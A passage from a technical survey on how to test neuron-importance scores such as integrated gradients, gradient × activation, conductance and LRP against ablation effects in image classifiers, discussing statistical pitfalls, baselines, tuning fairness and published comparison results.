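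Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*, may have run into this problem. They removed random groups of 10% to 40% of the filters from VGG-13, a 13-layer classifier, and recorded the squared change in loss. Their prediction was the sum of the squared first-order scores. The correlation fell to nearly zero as the groups grew. In a version of the network that they had retrained to make the filters' weights less alike, it stayed high. Lubana and colleagues blame the overlap between filters in the ordinary network and derive the term that the sum leaves out. If *a*ᵢ is the first-order effect of removing filter *i*, then

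(Σᵢ *a*ᵢ)² = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ

However, the last term comes from squaring the sum, so it is present even when the filters' effects are purely additive. If those effects follow a normal distribution around zero, the correlation between the sum of squares and the square of the sum is 1/√τ in a large network, or 0.1 for 100 filters. A result near zero in the ordinary network can therefore occur without any interaction between filters. The difference between the two networks still needs an explanation. Less redundancy is a plausible one, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a change in how often positive and negative effects cancel.

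Some outcomes have no sign. Cao and colleagues measure the overlap between a target neuron's top patches before and after the ablation, which falls whichever way the ablation disturbs the target neuron, so they add up absolute IG scores. Absolute sums are easier to defend here than for signed outcomes, but two disturbances in opposite directions can still cancel. Computing the correlation with both Σ|*s*ᵢ| and |Σ*s*ᵢ| takes no extra ablations and shows how much the choice matters.

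### Mixing sizes, averaging over sizes, and comparing layers

Computing one correlation over sets of different sizes inflates it, because larger sets have larger summed scores and removing them does more damage. Suppose that neurons' scores and effects are unrelated, that both have a mean and a standard deviation of 1, and that effects add up. Among sets of the same size, the correlation is then 0. If we pool equal numbers of sets of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 neurons from a large layer, set size has a mean of 17.2 and a variance of about 309. The summed scores and the summed effects each have a variance of 309 due to set size and 17.2 due to differences between sets of the same size, but only the part due to size is shared. The correlation is therefore 309/(309 + 17.2), or 0.95, even though the scores contain no information about which neurons matter. Giving every neuron a score of 1 produces an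 even higher correlation, 0.97.

Cao and colleagues mixed exactly these sizes in an experiment on whether the weight of the connection between a group of neurons and a target should be the sum or the average of the neurons' scores. They compared how well each correlated with the damage from removing the group. The sum has an advantage in this comparison regardless of the quality of the scores, because it grows with the group and the average doesn't. The experiment may still justify the sum as a connection weight, since larger groups do have more influence. But the correlations shouldn't be read as a measure of how well IG ranks neurons.

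Mixing groups that differ in scale can also hide agreement. In the 2016 experiment by Molchanov and colleagues on VGG-16, gradient × activation had an average Spearman correlation with the oracle of 0.73 within layers, but only 0.14 over all layers together before they rescaled the scores. Computing correlations separately for each layer or set size avoids both problems.

Averaging the correlations over τ avoids inflation but can hide the fact that two methods' curves cross. Suppose one method's correlation falls in a straight line from 0.9 at τ = 1 to 0.5 at τ = 50, and another's stays at 0.7. Both average 0.7 over all sizes in that range, but the first is clearly better at τ = 16, where its correlation is 0.78, and much worse at τ = 50. The average also depends on which sizes the tester includes. With sizes 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the first method averages 0.77 and appears better.

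Which of two methods does better may change with subset size. When Ancona and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels of a handwritten digit one by one, the order from single ablations did more damage at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from IG did more. They recommend single ablation for finding the few most important features and IG or DeepLIFT for effects that involve many features together. A single average over subset sizes cannot support this kind of advice. Cao and colleagues compare attribution methods only by the mean over all values of τ, so their comparison does not show which method is best for their default of 16 neurons.

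The same τ is also a different share of each layer, depending on the layer's size. Fifty neurons are 20% of a layer with 256 channels but only 2.4% of one with 2,048. If the correlation at τ = 50 is lower in the small layer, the scores may be worse there, or the test may have removed too large a share of the layer for a fair comparison. Comparisons between layers should therefore use the same share of neurons in each, such as 1%, 2% and 5%. An evaluation of a tool that always shows 16 neurons should use that count instead. Shah and colleagues use shares of the whole network, and 5% of the filters in their ResNet-50 is 1,136 filters spread over 49 layers. A result for sets of that size is weak evidence about a list of 16 neurons in one layer.

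Another limitation of random sets for such a tool is that they rarely include several of the most important neurons at once. Only about 12% of random sets of 16 neurons from a layer of 2,048 contain even one of the top 16. To measure the effect of removing important neurons together, one can ablate each method's top τ neurons, as Ghorbani and Zou did with Shapley values, and compare the damage.

### How precise the correlations are

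With *n* random sets, the standard error of a Pearson correlation *r* is roughly (1 − *r*²)/√(*n* − 1). For 500 sets, this is about 0.045 if the true correlation is zero and 0.023 if it is 0.7. Here *n* counts only the sets at a single τ, so if a tester divides 500 sets among 50 sizes, each size has only 10 sets and the standard error at zero correlation rises to 0.33.

These figures describe the uncertainty for one target, but a tester usually wants to know how well a method does across targets. Suppose the true correlations vary between target neurons with a standard deviation of 0.15. With ten targets and 500 sets per target, the standard error of the average is about 0.048. Using 5,000 sets per target hardly changes this, but using 20 targets lowers it to 0.034. Ancona and colleagues used only 100 sets per size for each input, which gives a standard error of 0.1 for one input at zero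 correlation. Averaging over 1,000 inputs reduces the error from sampling sets to about 0.003.

Every method should be tested on the same sets. This makes the comparison more precise and saves time, since each set needs to be ablated only once, however many methods are tested. The next table shows invented correlations for two methods on five targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Mean | Standard error |
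|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Method 2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Method 1 is better on every target, by nearly the same amount. The two means are still well within each other's margin of error because some targets are harder than others for both methods. This variation cancels when we take the difference between the methods on each target.

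A bootstrap turns these differences into a confidence interval. Each repetition draws a new list of targets at random from the original list, with the same length and allowing repeats, and computes the average difference between the methods. The middle 95% of the averages from several thousand repetitions is the interval. Each target should keep its results for all values of τ when it is drawn, so that the intervals along the curve come from the same resampled targets. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with only five or ten targets, and only adding more targets really fixes this.

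Targets that share images are not independent. In one experiment, Cao and colleagues took five target neurons from each of ten classes. Neurons from the same class respond to patches of the same photographs, so the 50 targets contain less information than 50 unrelated ones. In that case the bootstrap should draw whole classes, each with all five of its neurons.

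## Choosing comparison methods, layers and settings

A correlation of 0.7 between importance scores and ablation effects may be good or poor, depending on how well simpler scores do in the same layer. A fair test therefore includes several comparison methods. If some of them differ in only one respect, the test can also show why one beats another.

### Which methods to include

| Method | What it uses | What it is for |
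|---|---|---|
| Random order | nothing | the level that chance reaches |
| Weight norm (the overall size of a kernel's weights) | the kernel alone | whether scores need any images |
| Mean activation | activations | whether knowing how active a neuron is would be enough |
| Plain gradient | gradients at the photograph | whether sensitivity would be enough |
| Gradient × activation | both of these | the simplest estimate of zero ablation |
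| A rule-based method, such as LRP with the z⁺-rule | a changed backward pass | whether changing the rules helps |
| IG | gradients along a path | whether gradients away from the photograph help |
| Exhaustive ablation on other images | reruns of the network | the agreement that a near-perfect score would reach |

Random orders have an average rank correlation of 0 with the ablation ranking, but a single random order can score higher by luck. For a layer of *N* channels, the standard deviation of Spearman's ρ across random orders is 1/√(*N* − 1), which is 0.13 for 64 channels and 0.02 for 2,048. In a small early layer, a correlation of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. Testers should draw several hundred random orders and report the range of their correlations.

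Trivial controls can also expose a faulty test. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 measures of pixel-heatmap quality to nine real attribution methods and three dummies: random noise, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of the image. The dummies should rank near the bottom on any measure of whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. No such measure ranked all three low for every network and dataset, and two gave random noise a good rank on ResNet-50.

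In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues found a similar problem with neurons in BERT, an early language model. A common way to check a list of neurons is to train a small classifier on their activations and see how well it recognises, for example, nouns. A classifier trained on 100 of a layer's 768 neurons reached an accuracy of 0.95 to 0.98 when the neurons came from four ranking methods, and 0.92 when they were chosen at random. The check also favoured methods that resemble it, since the method with the highest accuracy ranks neurons by training a linear classifier.

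Fan and colleagues propose judging each method by how much its top neurons overlap with those of the other methods. This approach has its own bias, because three of their six methods are linear classifiers that differ only in a penalty term and can be expected to agree with each other. The same problem would arise in a ReLU image classifier if someone compared gradient × activation, ε-LRP, RelP and IG this way. The first three give the same ranking, so IG would score lowest regardless of its quality.

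### What the pairs isolate

Random order, mean activation, plain gradient and gradient × activation form a two-by-two design. Random order uses neither the activation nor the gradient, mean activation and plain gradient use one each, and gradient × activation uses both. Comparing plain gradient with gradient × activation isolates the effect of the activation, while comparing mean activation with gradient × activation isolates the effect of the gradient.

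The product of activation and gradient should rank neurons better than either factor alone, because it doesn't depend on how each neuron is scaled. If a neuron has a ReLU and the network has no batch normalisation, doubling the neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the network's output for any image nor the effect of zero ablation. The neuron's weight norm and mean activation double and the gradient with respect to its activation halves, but the product of activation and gradient stays the same. Rescaling neurons by different factors can therefore change their order by weight norm, mean activation or plain gradient almost arbitrarily, without changing what the network computes.

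Weight norm has a further problem in networks with batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of each kernel's weights. Before computing the norm, a tester should merge the batch normalisation into the convolution by multiplying each kernel's weights by γ/σ, where γ is the learned scale and σ is the standard deviation used in the normalisation.

Comparing gradient × activation with IG shows the effect of integrating along a path, as long as both use the same layer, images and rule for summing over positions, and a reference activation of zero. IG with one step, taken at the actual activation, is gradient × activation, so adding steps shows how much the rest of the path contributes. Comparing straight-path IG with conductance shows the effect of following the activations' curved path instead of a straight line, but only if both start from the activations on the same reference image. If conductance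 starts from a black image and IG from zero activations, the methods can differ in both starting point and path shape.

The z⁺-rule is a better choice of rule-based method than ε-LRP, which duplicates gradient × activation in these networks. The z⁺-rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions. Suppose a later neuron has relevance 10 and no bias, and three neurons contribute 3, 2 and −4 to it. The ε-rule gives them relevances of 30, 20 and −40. The z⁺-rule gives them 6, 4 and 0, so the third neuron gets none even though it has the largest effect on the later one. Comparing the z⁺-rule with gradient × activation shows whether ignoring negative contributions helps or hurts.

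Exhaustively ablating one small layer, rather than the whole network, is enough to measure how reliable the ablation ranking is on separate images. In a layer of 64 channels, a tester can also ablate all 2,016 pairs. A layer of 16 channels has only 65,536 possible sets of channels, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

### Knockoffs and NeuCEPT

Knockoffs are an alternative method that needs no gradients. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) developed one version in *Panning for Gold* for problems such as finding which of many thousands of genetic variations affect a disease. The goal is to find the Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes the others uninformative about the outcome. Since nobody can recover this set without error from limited data, the method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected variables that do not belong to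 the set.

Applied to neurons, the procedure works as follows:

1. For each neuron, generate an artificial copy of its activations without looking at the target. The copy must relate to the other neurons as the original does, so that swapping the two would leave the joint distribution of all neurons and copies unchanged.
2. Fit a model that predicts the target from all neurons and copies together, and measure how strongly it relies on each.
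3. Let *W*ᵢ be the strength of neuron *i* minus the strength of its copy.
4. Find the smallest threshold *t* > 0 for which (1 + the number of neurons with *W*ᵢ ≤ −*t*) / (the number with *W*ᵢ ≥ *t*) is at most *q*, the false discovery rate one will accept. Select the neurons with *W*ᵢ ≥ *t*.

A neuron outside the blanket is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so the number of neurons that lose by at least *t* estimates how many neurons outside the blanket win by at least *t*. If 15 neurons win by that margin and two lose by it, adding 1 to the losses gives a ratio of 3/15, or 0.2, so a tester who accepts a rate of 20% can select all 15. Because of the added 1, the method selects either no neurons or at least five at this rate.

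Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, use knockoffs to find what they call critical neurons. Ideally, they would find the Markov blanket of a class logit in the last hidden layer, then the blanket of those neurons in the layer before, and so on down. They prove that the logit's blanket in each layer lies inside the set this chain would produce. They can therefore run knockoffs on each layer separately and keep the guarantee on precision, the share of selected neurons that belong. The guarantee does not limit how many critical neurons the method misses. It also requires knowing the joint distribution of the variables. For a layer's activations, that distribution can only be estimated, and Candès and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that an estimate is good enough.

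Belonging to the blanket is also quite different from having a large ablation effect. If a logit is a weighted sum of neurons, every neuron with a nonzero weight normally belongs to the blanket, even if removing it changes the logit by only 0.001. A neuron with the same activation on every photograph of the class does not belong, because it carries no information about how the logit varies, although setting it to zero could do great damage. If two neurons always have equal activations, each makes the other uninformative, so the blanket is not unique and either neuron can take the other's place in it.

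Vu and colleagues instead ask whether a network reaches the same prediction in different ways. In Inception-v3, they found a neuron that was active for only one of two groups of goldfish pictures, single fish and shoals. This neuron was not among the most active for the class. In a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, their method separated out a group of positive predictions of which only 36.7% were correct, compared with 60.6% of all positive predictions. An importance ranking might well miss these useful findings.

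Cao and colleagues include knockoffs in their comparison of neuron-scoring methods. The fair comparison is between the *k* neurons that knockoffs select and the top *k* of every other method. A rank correlation over the whole layer would be unfair because knockoffs aren't designed to rank every neuron.

### Early, middle and late layers

A score's accuracy depends on how much of the network lies between the scored layer and the target. Gradient × activation is wrong only when a later ReLU or pooling window switches, and a late layer has fewer ReLUs and pooling windows after it than an early one. Testing a method only near the output will therefore tend to overstate its accuracy at earlier layers.

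ResNet-50 is an extreme case because only an average over positions and a weighted sum follow its last residual block. Both are linear, so gradient × activation, IG from zero and zero ablation give identical numbers for a class logit at that block's output. Testing there is a good way to check the code, but it cannot show which method is better. To compare the methods in a late layer, a tester can use the output of the previous block. VGG networks do not have this problem, because three fully connected layers follow their last convolution.

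The outputs of residual blocks are a natural place to test, since all the image information that reaches the classifier passes through them. Conductance satisfies completeness there, but not across the kernels inside a block, because the skip connection carries part of the signal around them. The 16 blocks in ResNet-50 form four stages, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 output channels. Testing one block per stage is enough, because the blocks in a stage all add to the same channels and so do not provide independent evidence.

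Ranking neurons across layers is a separate task from ranking them within one, because the scale of some scores varies with depth. To correct for this, Molchanov and colleagues divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer before merging the lists. This assumes that all layers are equally important overall. Suppose the ablation effects are 4 and 3 in one layer and 0.4 and 0.3 in another. Rescaling would turn scores that matched these effects exactly into 0.8 and 0.6 in both layers, removing the tenfold difference between them. Scores that estimate ablation effects in units of the logit may do better without rescaling. A tester should report results with and without rescaling, treating every method the same way in each.

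### Methods that differ only because their layers do

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows how easily one can mistake a difference between layers for a difference between methods. Grad-CAM weights each channel's map by its average gradient and adds up the maps. Researchers normally apply it to the last convolutional layer but apply IG and gradient × input to the pixels, so Grad-CAM has to explain only a small part of the network.

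One test joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, asked each method to explain one of the classes, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the photograph of that class. A method that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. Integrated gradients (IG) and gradient × input did poorly when applied to the input pixels, but did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the last layer. Grad-CAM did poorly in early layers.

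They also checked whether two methods do well on the same images, by computing the Spearman correlation between the methods' scores across grids. In the last layer of VGG19, all the methods' scores correlated moderately to strongly with each other, but the correlations were lower when the layers differed. The next table compares Grad-CAM in the last layer with two methods applied to the pixels, before and after blurring their heatmaps with a kernel 129 pixels wide.

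| Pixel method | Network | Original heatmap | Blurred heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| IG | ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Gradient × input | VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A large part of the apparent disagreement between IG and Grad-CAM came from fine-grained noise in the pixel heatmaps. (For IG on VGG19, another passage of the same paper gives 0.34 and 0.80.) Blurring helped gradient × input much less in ResNet152. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, and a version of VGG19 with batch normalisation showed the same weakness.

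Some of the agreement in the last layer is mathematically guaranteed. ResNet152 has the same linear ending as ResNet-50, so gradient × activation, IG from zero and Grad-CAM produce the same positive heatmap there, up to a constant factor. The agreement in VGG19 is more informative. The test also measures whether attribution falls on the right photograph, not whether the highlighted features matter to the network. Still, the same confusion could arise with neurons if, for example, one paper reports IG for an early layer and another reports gradient × activation for a late one.

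### Settings and tuning effort

Researchers should report the number of steps for IG, the number of samples for methods that add noise or draw random references, and the reference used. Stassin and colleagues, for example, used 50 steps for IG and 50 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. For IG on neurons, researchers can choose the number of steps without looking at the ablation results by increasing it until the ranking stops changing.

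Rule-based methods have more settings to adjust. The γ-rule is a version of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 0 it is the ε-rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z⁺-rule. Rao and colleagues found that values of γ up to 0.01 gave poor localisation, particularly at the pixels, while larger values did well in every layer. They also showed that adding a layer whose extra neurons cancel out, which leaves the network's function unchanged, can make the z⁺-rule assign nearly all attribution to regions that cannot affect the output. The name "LRP" therefore doesn't identify a specific method unless a paper also gives the rule, its parameters and the treatment of batch normalisation.

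A new method can easily win a comparison if it is the only one tuned. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes a family of LRP variants but tunes every method that has settings, trying 2,021 configurations in total on 50 validation images. It then evaluates the chosen configurations once on 565 other images. On ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier, the new family placed 51% of the attribution inside the object's outline at its default settings, which was less than the best tuned rival's 64%. Tuning raised the family's share to 71%.

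Giving every method the same kind of search still somewhat favors methods with more settings, because a method with five adjustable settings gets more attempts than one with a single setting. In this case, the new family kept its advantage on a second dataset, where it used its old settings and the other methods could be tuned again. But the best method also depended on the measure. Other LRP variants did best when measured by how far the output fell as the highest-scoring pixels were removed, and the untuned version of the new family was the most stable under small changes to the image.

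Separate test images are essential. If 100 configurations are equally good and their validation results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best one will look about 0.075 better than it is. A test on neurons should use different images, and different target neurons or classes, for choosing settings than for the final ablation ranking.

The replacement value used in the ablation is one of the settings to vary. Stassin and colleagues replaced pixels with black, white or two kinds of random values and ranked the attribution methods each time. On most measures the ranking changed considerably, and for some pairs of replacement values Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings was below 0.2. When testers vary the replacement value for neurons, they should change the reference activation to match, or the test will measure the mismatch between the two.

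### One network is not enough

Meta-Rank, a 2024 benchmark by Duan, Li and colleagues, shows how much the top-ranked method depends on the set-up. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, they ranked eight pixel-attribution methods in 26 combinations of six convolutional networks, four datasets and two protocols. One protocol removes the highest-scoring pixels first and the other removes the lowest-scoring first. They computed Spearman correlations between the rankings of methods and called a correlation above 0.8 strong.

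| What differed between the two rankings | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Protocol | 0 of 9 |

A more elaborate method of filling in the removed pixels, designed to make the two protocols agree, produced no strong correlations in the four cases tested. The rankings were much more stable between checkpoints of a single training run, so testing several checkpoints is a poor substitute for testing several networks.

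With only eight methods, however, a few near-ties can lower a correlation considerably. Duan and colleagues' overall ranking puts gradient × input, IG and DeepLIFT at the top, with saliency, LRP and guided backpropagation close together in the middle. Reversing the order within each of these two groups lowers Spearman's ρ to 0.81, and swapping the last two methods as well lowers it to 0.79. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from methods that are about equally good. For example, the overall scores of gradient × input and IG, 2.32 and 2.07, correspond to the first beating the second in only about 56% of cases.

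These results are about pixels, and the order of the methods may not carry over to neurons. But they make it hard to trust a neuron ranking tested on only one network. A reasonable minimum is one network with skip connections and batch normalisation, such as ResNet-50, and one with neither, such as VGG-16. For each pair of methods, the test should report the difference in every network with a confidence interval, because ranks alone don't show which methods are nearly tied.

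### Randomised weights and severed connections

Another control replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, one layer after another starting at the output, and recomputes the scores after each layer. If the scores hardly change, they can't reflect what the network has learned. *Playing the Network Backward* credits this check to Adebayo and colleagues (2018). In its experiments on VGG-16, heatmaps from ε-LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals after the randomisation was complete.

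For neurons, the randomisation check makes sense only if the scored layer and all earlier layers are left unchanged. Otherwise each channel becomes a different detector, and a low correlation is guaranteed. When only the later layers are randomised, weight norm and mean activation keep exactly the same ranking, which confirms that they do not depend on the target. Gradient × activation should keep part of its ranking, because the activations have not changed. Even if the new gradients are unrelated to the old, the logarithms of the old and new scores correlate at 0.5 when the logarithms of the activations and of the absolute gradients are independent of each other and have equal variance across neurons. A correlation of that size therefore does not mean the method has failed.

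Repeating the ablations in the randomised network gives a clearer answer, because the ablation ranking changes too and a good score should change to match it. If the network uses batch normalisation, the stored means and standard deviations need recomputing first. A large change in the scores is not enough by itself. Stassin and colleagues found that random noise did well on the randomisation check simply because it is different every time.

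Rao and colleagues used a control for which part of the answer is known. They cut connections so that only one photograph in each grid could affect the logit. IG and gradient × input assigned no attribution to the other photographs, but Grad-CAM also highlighted a second photograph of the same class. The equivalent for neurons is to set all outgoing weights of some randomly chosen channels to zero. Their ablation effects and their scores under gradient × activation and IG are then exactly zero, but mean activation may still rank them first. A good scoring method must pass this control, but the control doesn't test how the method orders the remaining channels.

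### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Does the test include random orders, mean activation and gradient × activation? Without them, a high correlation for IG could have a trivial cause.
- Do the scores and the ablations use the same layer, the same point in the network and the same absent value?
- Is the rest of the network after the tested layer linear? If so, several methods have to agree.
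- Does the measure suit the use, such as top-16 overlap for a tool that shows 16 neurons?
- Does the yardstick favour one of the methods?
- Did every method get a comparable search over settings, on images that the final test does not use?
- Could someone else rerun the test from the stated steps, samples, references and LRP rules?
- Are there at least two kinds of network, several layers and enough independent targets for a paired confidence interval?
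- Do the results appear separately for each layer and subset size?

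## Tests of importance for the predicted class

In most published tests that remove channels one at a time from image classifiers, gradient × activation agrees best with the ablation effects. Other scores do better when researchers remove many neurons together or measure something other than single ablations. Most of these tests date from 2016 to 2021, and no two use quite the same methods, target and networks.

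### GoogLeNet: ablation and feature selection

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet, a classifier trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance for the predicted class's logit. They ablated these filters one at a time and computed the Pearson correlation between the filters' conductances and the resulting drops in the logit. They then repeated the process with three other importance scores.

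They also tested whether the scores find filters that help recognise a class. They chose four groups of five classes (dog breeds, types of boat and two random groups), with about 30 photographs per class for training and 20 for testing. For each score, they kept the few filters with the highest totals for any class in the group and trained a linear classifier on them.

| Score | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
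|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |

Gradient × activation has the highest correlation, but conductance gives the best classifier at every number of filters. With at most 400 test photographs, the standard error of each accuracy is around two percentage points. Conductance's 12-point lead at five filters is therefore clear, but its 3.4-point lead at 20 filters could be due to chance.

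Conductance and ablation can rank the same two filters in opposite orders. Suppose filter A has an activation of 5 on every photograph and on the black reference image, while filter B has an activation of 3 on photographs of meerkats and 0 on everything else. The gradient of the *meerkat* logit is 1 for both. On a meerkat photograph, ablating A lowers the logit by 5 and ablating B lowers it by 3, and gradient × activation gives exactly these scores. If A's activation also stays constant as the image fades in from black, its conductance is 0, so conductance ranks B first. This reverses the ablation ranking, but B is the only one of the two filters that helps the classifier distinguish meerkats from other classes. Redundancy could also reverse the order, because conductance can be high for filters that have little effect when ablated alone. The results don't show which explanation matters more.

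Dhamdhere and colleagues expected gradient × activation to do well on ablation because removing filters one by one is much like computing a gradient with a large step. The test does separate conductance and gradient × activation from the other two scores, which was its main purpose.

The correlations may also be hard to compare with each other, because Dhamdhere and colleagues seem to have tested each score on its own top ten filters, although the paper doesn't state this outright. If so, the four correlations cover different filters and depend on how much the effects of those filters vary. Suppose two scores are equally accurate, with random errors that have a variance of 1. If the effects of the tested filters have a variance of 9 for one score and 1 for the other, the correlations are about 0.95 and 0.71.

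A correlation within the top ten also can't show whether important filters were left out of it. A score's top ten could be nearly useless filters in perfect order, and the correlation would still be 1. Combining the four top tens into one set and testing every score on the whole set would avoid both problems.

Dhamdhere and colleagues also removed filters in order of conductance until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only five images. They report no such figure for gradient × activation, although conductance would have the best chance of beating it in a test that removes filters together.

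They repeated the correlation test on a convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, using 100 sentences and a layer of 256 filters. The average correlations were 0.99 for gradient × activation, 0.88 for conductance, 0.19 for activation and −0.43 for internal influence. The description of this test doesn't mention selecting ten filters, so the result supports the same order without that complication. However, only a pooling step, a layer of ten neurons and the output follow the filters, so the slope can change in very few places and gradient × activation was almost certain to do well.

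Internal influence has a negative correlation because it leaves out the factor for the neuron's change. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace the negative correlation to the word embeddings, whose values are mostly negative. The omission did less harm in GoogLeNet, where pixels start from black and can only get brighter.

### Predicting the size of a joint effect

Shrikumar and colleagues used a small classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each image, they took the 10% of neurons in a convolutional layer whose activations differed most from their activations on a black image. They set all these neurons to their black-image activations at once and compared the resulting change in the output with the change predicted by summing the neurons' scores. The next table gives the mean absolute difference between the two.

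| Score | First convolutional layer | Second convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient × change from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in all layers | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The default version of DeepLIFT, which uses the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, reduced the error by 43% in the second layer and by 8% in the first. It was also much faster to compute than conductance. The other methods were nearly tied. Adding steps to the path made no difference, and a single gradient at the image did as well as 100 along the path. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the single gradient may not do as well elsewhere, because it is vulnerable to saturation.

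This set-up is fairer than the GoogLeNet test because every method had to predict the effect of removing the same neurons, and because the scores and the ablation used the same reference activations. But it tests how well the scores predict the size of a joint effect, not whether they put the neurons in the right order. For example, if three neurons have effects of 3, 2 and 1 that add up to 6, scores of 6, 4 and 2 order them perfectly but overestimate the total by 6, while scores of 1, 2 and 3 reverse the order but predict the total exactly. DeepLIFT's advantage is therefore evidence for using it to estimate what a large group of neurons contributes, but not direct evidence that it identifies the most important ones.

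### Channel rankings for pruning

The 2016 pruning study by Molchanov and colleagues compared a larger number of simple scores than either of these and covered whole layers. Its target was the loss rather than a class logit. Molchanov and colleagues took versions of VGG-16 and AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers, that had been trained on ImageNet and retrained them to recognise 200 species of bird or 102 kinds of flower. They also tested AlexNet on ImageNet itself. They removed one channel at a time, recorded the absolute change in the loss and computed Spearman's ρ between these changes and each score. The table gives the average correlation within layers.

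| Network and images | Weight norm | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activation | Optimal brain damage | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

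Optimal brain damage, a pruning score from 1990, estimates the change in loss from the second derivative and assumes that the first derivative is zero after training. Gradient × activation instead keeps only the first-order term, and it did clearly best in all four retrained networks. Two other scores did worse. One, based on how often a channel is active, reached at most 0.54 within layers. The other, based on the mutual information between activations and labels, reached 0.28 in the one network where it was tested.

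The order of methods is quite different for AlexNet on ImageNet, so it should not be treated as fixed. Gradient × activation only ties with optimal brain damage, and weight norm, nearly useless in the retrained networks, is just behind at 0.57. For a ranking across all layers, optimal brain damage (0.72) and weight norm (0.67) both beat gradient × activation (0.55 after rescaling). A possible reason is that retraining on birds or flowers leaves many channels unimportant and mostly inactive, but with large weights from their earlier training. Activation would then be a better guide to their importance than weight norm. A network tested on its original task would have fewer such channels.

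Molchanov and colleagues' comparison probably understates how well gradient × activation predicts the effect of ablation. The score averages absolute values over the images, while the ablation effect is the absolute value of the change in the average loss. This mismatch would lower the correlation even if gradient × activation perfectly predicted the change in loss on every image.

For VGG-16 on birds, the rank correlation for gradient × activation was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.90 in the second. It fell to 0.54 in the eighth and was 0.77 in the thirteenth and last, where mean activation did equally well. The nonlinearity between a layer and the target can't be the only factor, because the first layer should then have had the lowest correlation. A rank correlation also depends on how far apart the true effects are. Channels in early layers tended to have larger effects in this network,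 and small effects are harder to put in order, so a low correlation in a middle layer may reflect many channels with effects close to zero.

Molchanov and colleagues also tried combining gradient × activation with mean activation, but the gain was negligible. Among the 10% of channels with the lowest gradient × activation, the score followed activation more closely than it did the gradient. Pruning depends on these channels, so a method can look good for pruning largely because it detects inactive channels.

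### Three ImageNet networks

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger networks, all trained on ImageNet. They removed each filter in turn and recorded the squared change in loss on a few thousand images. Their new score places a gate after batch normalisation, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the gate, and squares it. For a channel with learned scale γ and shift β, this equals

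(γ·∂*E*/∂γ + β·∂*E*/∂β)²

where *E* is the loss. The score therefore needs only two parameter gradients per channel. In the next table, each cell gives Spearman's ρ averaged within layers, then for all layers together.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 with batch normalisation | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate after batch normalisation | 0.870, 0.965 | 0.974, 0.999 | 0.849, 0.932 |
| Same gate, gradient squared for each image | 0.817, 0.944 | 0.800, 0.982 | 0.898, 0.944 |
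| Sum of squared weight × gradient over the kernel | 0.740, 0.874 | 0.627, 0.983 | 0.836, 0.817 |
| Their score from 2016 | 0.586, 0.287 | 0.581, 0.968 | 0.699, 0.472 |
| Weight norm | 0.651, 0.587 | 0.603, 0.812 | 0.737, 0.300 |
| Size of the batch-normalisation scale | 0.405, 0.807 | 0.438, 0.257 | 0.471, 0.597 |

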